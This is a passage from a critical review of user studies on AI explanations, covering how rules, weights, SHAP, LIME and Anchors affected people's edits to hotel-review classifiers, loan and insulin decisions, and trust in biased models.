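Forgetting seems to have mattered less than in forward simulation. In CoXAM, hiding the wine tree lowered success at threshold crossing by only 4 points. Rawshan and colleagues suggest that people had absorbed the explanations during the earlier session, which always came first.

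All these estimates depend on a model that fits this task less well than it fits the forward predictions. The correlation between simulated and real success rates was 0.72, compared with 0.91 for the forward predictions, and the typical error was 5.5 percentage points, compared with 1.8.

CoXAM's lead over a simpler model is also smaller than it looks. The simpler model assumes that people choose attributes in proportion to their importance to the network. CoXAM's published BIC is lower in all six groups, but it leaves out the penalty for the model's three adjustable parameters. With that penalty, the two models are within about 2 BIC points of each other in five of the groups.

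It would be more direct to apply the participants' own changes to the tree and the formula. Rawshan and colleagues report that comparison only for simulated readers. If the participants' changes also worked much more often on the tree than on the network, that would confirm that the tree was at fault.

### Editing hotel reviews

Weights can also help people change a model's decision about a text. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) used models that classify hotel reviews as genuine or fake. People are only about 60% accurate at this task, so participants couldn't rely much on their own judgement of what makes a review fake.

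The 173 participants, recruited through Mechanical Turk, each worked on 20 practice reviews and 10 test reviews. For each review, they guessed the model's prediction, then edited the text to make the model less confident in its prediction. They weren't allowed to change the experience the review described. For example, they could change "My husband and I" to "We", but they couldn't add that the staff were unfriendly. The model's prediction and confidence updated as they typed.

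Participants saw explanations only during practice, as highlighted words. For some participants, the model was a logistic regression with a weight for each word. For others, it was BERT, a neural network for text, explained by one of several methods. Two of these methods, LIME and integrated gradients, were local. Another was a global surrogate, a weighted sum that imitated BERT with about 88% fidelity. One group saw the surrogate's weights and its 20 strongest words for each class.

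| Model | Explanation during practice | Predictions reversed in practice | Predictions reversed in the test | Average fall in confidence in the test, in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic regression | None | 8.2% | 15.0% | 5.9 |
| Logistic regression | Its weights | 36.7% | 16.0% | 8.9 |
| BERT | None | 15.0% | 12.4% | 9.2 |
| BERT | LIME | 14.4% | 7.7% | 6.1 |
| BERT | Integrated gradients | 23.6% | 13.6% | 10.4 |
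| BERT | Surrogate's weights | 32.2% | 21.3% | 14.9 |
| BERT | Surrogate's weights and word lists | 40.6% | 31.6% | 23.6 |

People who could see the logistic regression's weights reversed more than four times as many predictions as people who couldn't. They lost most of that advantage in the test, when they no longer had the highlights. There, they reversed about as many predictions as the group without explanations and lowered the model's confidence by only 3 points more. Arora and colleagues call this 3-point difference significant at the 5% level in the text, but their table marks it as significant only at the 10% level, and its confidence interval runs from −0.2 to 6.0.

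The word lists had a much clearer effect. The group that got them reversed about 19 percentage points more of BERT's predictions in the test than the group without explanations (interval 11 to 27). About one in five edits by the group with the lists used a word from them. The surrogate's weights without the lists had a smaller effect that could be due to chance, and LIME didn't help. People could apparently remember and use a short list of words that count for each class, which was the same for every review.

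None of the explanations made people better at predicting the models. Accuracy was between 53% and 61% in every group, not far above guessing. Predicting a model requires combining everything in the review, but knowing a few words and which way they shift its prediction can be enough to lower its confidence. The wine experiment had tested both skills but didn't separate them this clearly.

Rawshan and colleagues cite this study as evidence for weights, but none of its participants saw rules. A list of rules about telltale words might have worked just as well. Participants also saw the effect of each edit before trying another, and they made an average of 7.5 edits per review. People in the wine experiment never learned whether their changes worked, and a loan applicant usually gets one attempt and a long wait. The earlier counterfactual test by Hase and Bansal doesn't provide the missing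 evidence, because the experimenters chose the changes.

### Whether to take the advice

A loan officer can already see the model's recommendation, so they don't need an explanation to predict it. The explanation helps only if it shows that the recommendation has a bad basis, and the officer has to know something about lending to notice that. An officer who understands the model perfectly but knows nothing else about loans has no reason to disagree with it.

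Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions*, tested rules and weights on this kind of decision. They recruited 288 people through Prolific, most of whom had little experience with loans. Participants accepted or rejected eight loan applications after practising on eight others, and earned a bonus for each correct decision. One group decided without AI help. Another saw an AI's recommendation, its confidence in that recommendation and its overall accuracy of 83%. Four more groups saw all this plus an explanation.

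One group saw rules from Anchors, with their precision and coverage. Another saw the closest thing to weights, bars from SHAP, a local method that divides a prediction among the attributes. Each bar showed how much an attribute counted for or against the prediction. A third group saw similar past applications, and a fourth saw altered versions of the current application that would get a different answer. The AI was a random forest, so none of these explanations was the model itself.

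No two groups differed significantly in how often people made the right decision. The effects of SHAP (p = .035) and the altered applications (p = .015) came close to significance, but Cau and Spano had set a stricter limit of .01 because they were testing several hypotheses. They planned the study to detect medium-sized effects, so it could have missed a small advantage for either rules or weights.

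People responded much more to the AI's stated confidence than to the form of the explanation.

| AI's recommendation | Confidence | Loans | People who followed it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | High | 2 | 85% and 90% |
| Correct | Low | 3 | 44%, 56% and 71% |
| Wrong | High | 2 | 73% and 85% |
| Wrong | Low | 1 | 72% |

On average, participants made the right decision on the eight loans about 52% of the time. Always following the AI would have given 62.5%, because its recommendations were correct for five of the eight. Cau and Spano deliberately included more mistakes than the AI's stated accuracy of 83% would suggest, to see whether people would follow it too readily. Participants followed most of the wrong recommendations, but they also rejected many correct ones.

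The participants' comments suggest why the explanations helped so little. Twelve people found the rules useful and easy to understand, but another twelve said the rules were hard to understand or lacked reasons. Eight found the SHAP bars helpful, while ten wanted to know where the weights came from. Both groups of critics were asking why the model treats an attribute as it does. Readers can't tell from an income threshold or an income bar whether the model treats income sensibly.

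In an earlier study of stock trading, Cau and other researchers found that when the AI was confident and wrong, people followed it more often if they saw similar past cases than if they saw either rules or weights showing the contributions of attributes. They did not find a difference between rules and weights.

### A second look at the loan data

*The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all* (Cau and Spano, 2025) later combined part of the loan study with a study of job applications, for a total of 242 people. When the AI's recommendation was correct, people with SHAP-style explanations made better decisions than people with the alternatives (p = .030). The paper's regression implies that the share of correct decisions rose from about 49% to 59% when the AI's confidence was low, and from about 73% to 81% when it was high.

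This apparent advantage of weights may not be an advantage over rules, because not all the alternatives were rules. Cau and Spano compared SHAP with Anchors on the loans, and a local explanation with a global summary of the model on the job applications. They were interested in the difference between local and global explanations, and counted Anchors as global even though an anchor also explains a single prediction. Their result could be due to the form of the explanations, their scope or both.

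It is also weak evidence of understanding. The AI's recommendations were correct in these cases, so people who blindly followed every one would have scored 100%.

Cases in which the AI was wrong are more informative, but the analysis covers only 133 such decisions, all with low confidence. SHAP-style explanations seemed to make people who dislike demanding mental work less likely to follow the wrong advice, and people who enjoy such work more likely to follow it (p = .041 for the difference between the two effects).

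The size of these effects is unclear. The text gives a fall from 28% to 11% for people who dislike mental work and a rise from 17% to 24% for those who enjoy it. For the job applications, however, the published regression implies a fall from 81% to 62% and a rise from 67% to 80%. So few decisions and such different figures are weak evidence for choosing an explanation based on someone's personality.

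### Rules can persuade people of wrong advice

In *Evaluating XAI*, van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2020) found that plain rules were no less persuasive than examples of similar past situations. They had predicted that rules would be less persuasive, because a rule only gives facts about the system. In their study, healthy people imagined that they had type 1 diabetes and had to choose an insulin dose with the help of an advice system. Some got rules, for example that the system advised a lower dose because the temperature was below 10 degrees and would have advised a normal dose above 30. Others got examples or no explanation.

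The rules slightly improved people's understanding of the system. But in a separate experiment, both rules and examples made people more likely to follow the system's advice even when it was wrong, and neither led to better decisions than no explanation. Van der Waa and colleagues suggest that both gave details about a single decision without the reasons behind it. For example, a person who learns that the system switches doses at a certain temperature still doesn't know whether temperature should matter that much.

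These experiments can't show that rules are more persuasive than weights, because no participant saw weights. Weights can have a similar effect, as they did in the apartment experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, though not when people estimated the prices before seeing the model. Cau and Spano showed participants the AI's recommendation from the start, which may have made it harder for them to form their own opinion with either kind of explanation. Asking the officer for a first decision before showing the recommendation might help more than switching from rules to weights.

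### Better understanding, less trust

*Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* compared loan displays for biased models and found that people who understood the models better trusted them less. Trust here meant believing that the model was accurate and being willing to let it decide on a loan for oneself or for others.

This was mostly because people who understood a model better were also more likely to notice its bias. To test this, the researchers varied the displays and the models separately. Making the model fairer raised trust by 0.44 standard deviations. Changing only the display so that people noticed less of the bias raised trust by 0.19 standard deviations, even though the model was just as unfair.

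Anchors had the lowest comprehension scores, so if the same pattern held, people would trust an unfair model more when it was explained by Anchors, which would count against the method. But those scores came from questions that favoured weights, and a rule that includes an applicant's sex as a condition might reveal bias just as clearly as a coloured bar. An anchor that leaves sex out, however, can give a false impression of fairness, since the model may still use that feature.
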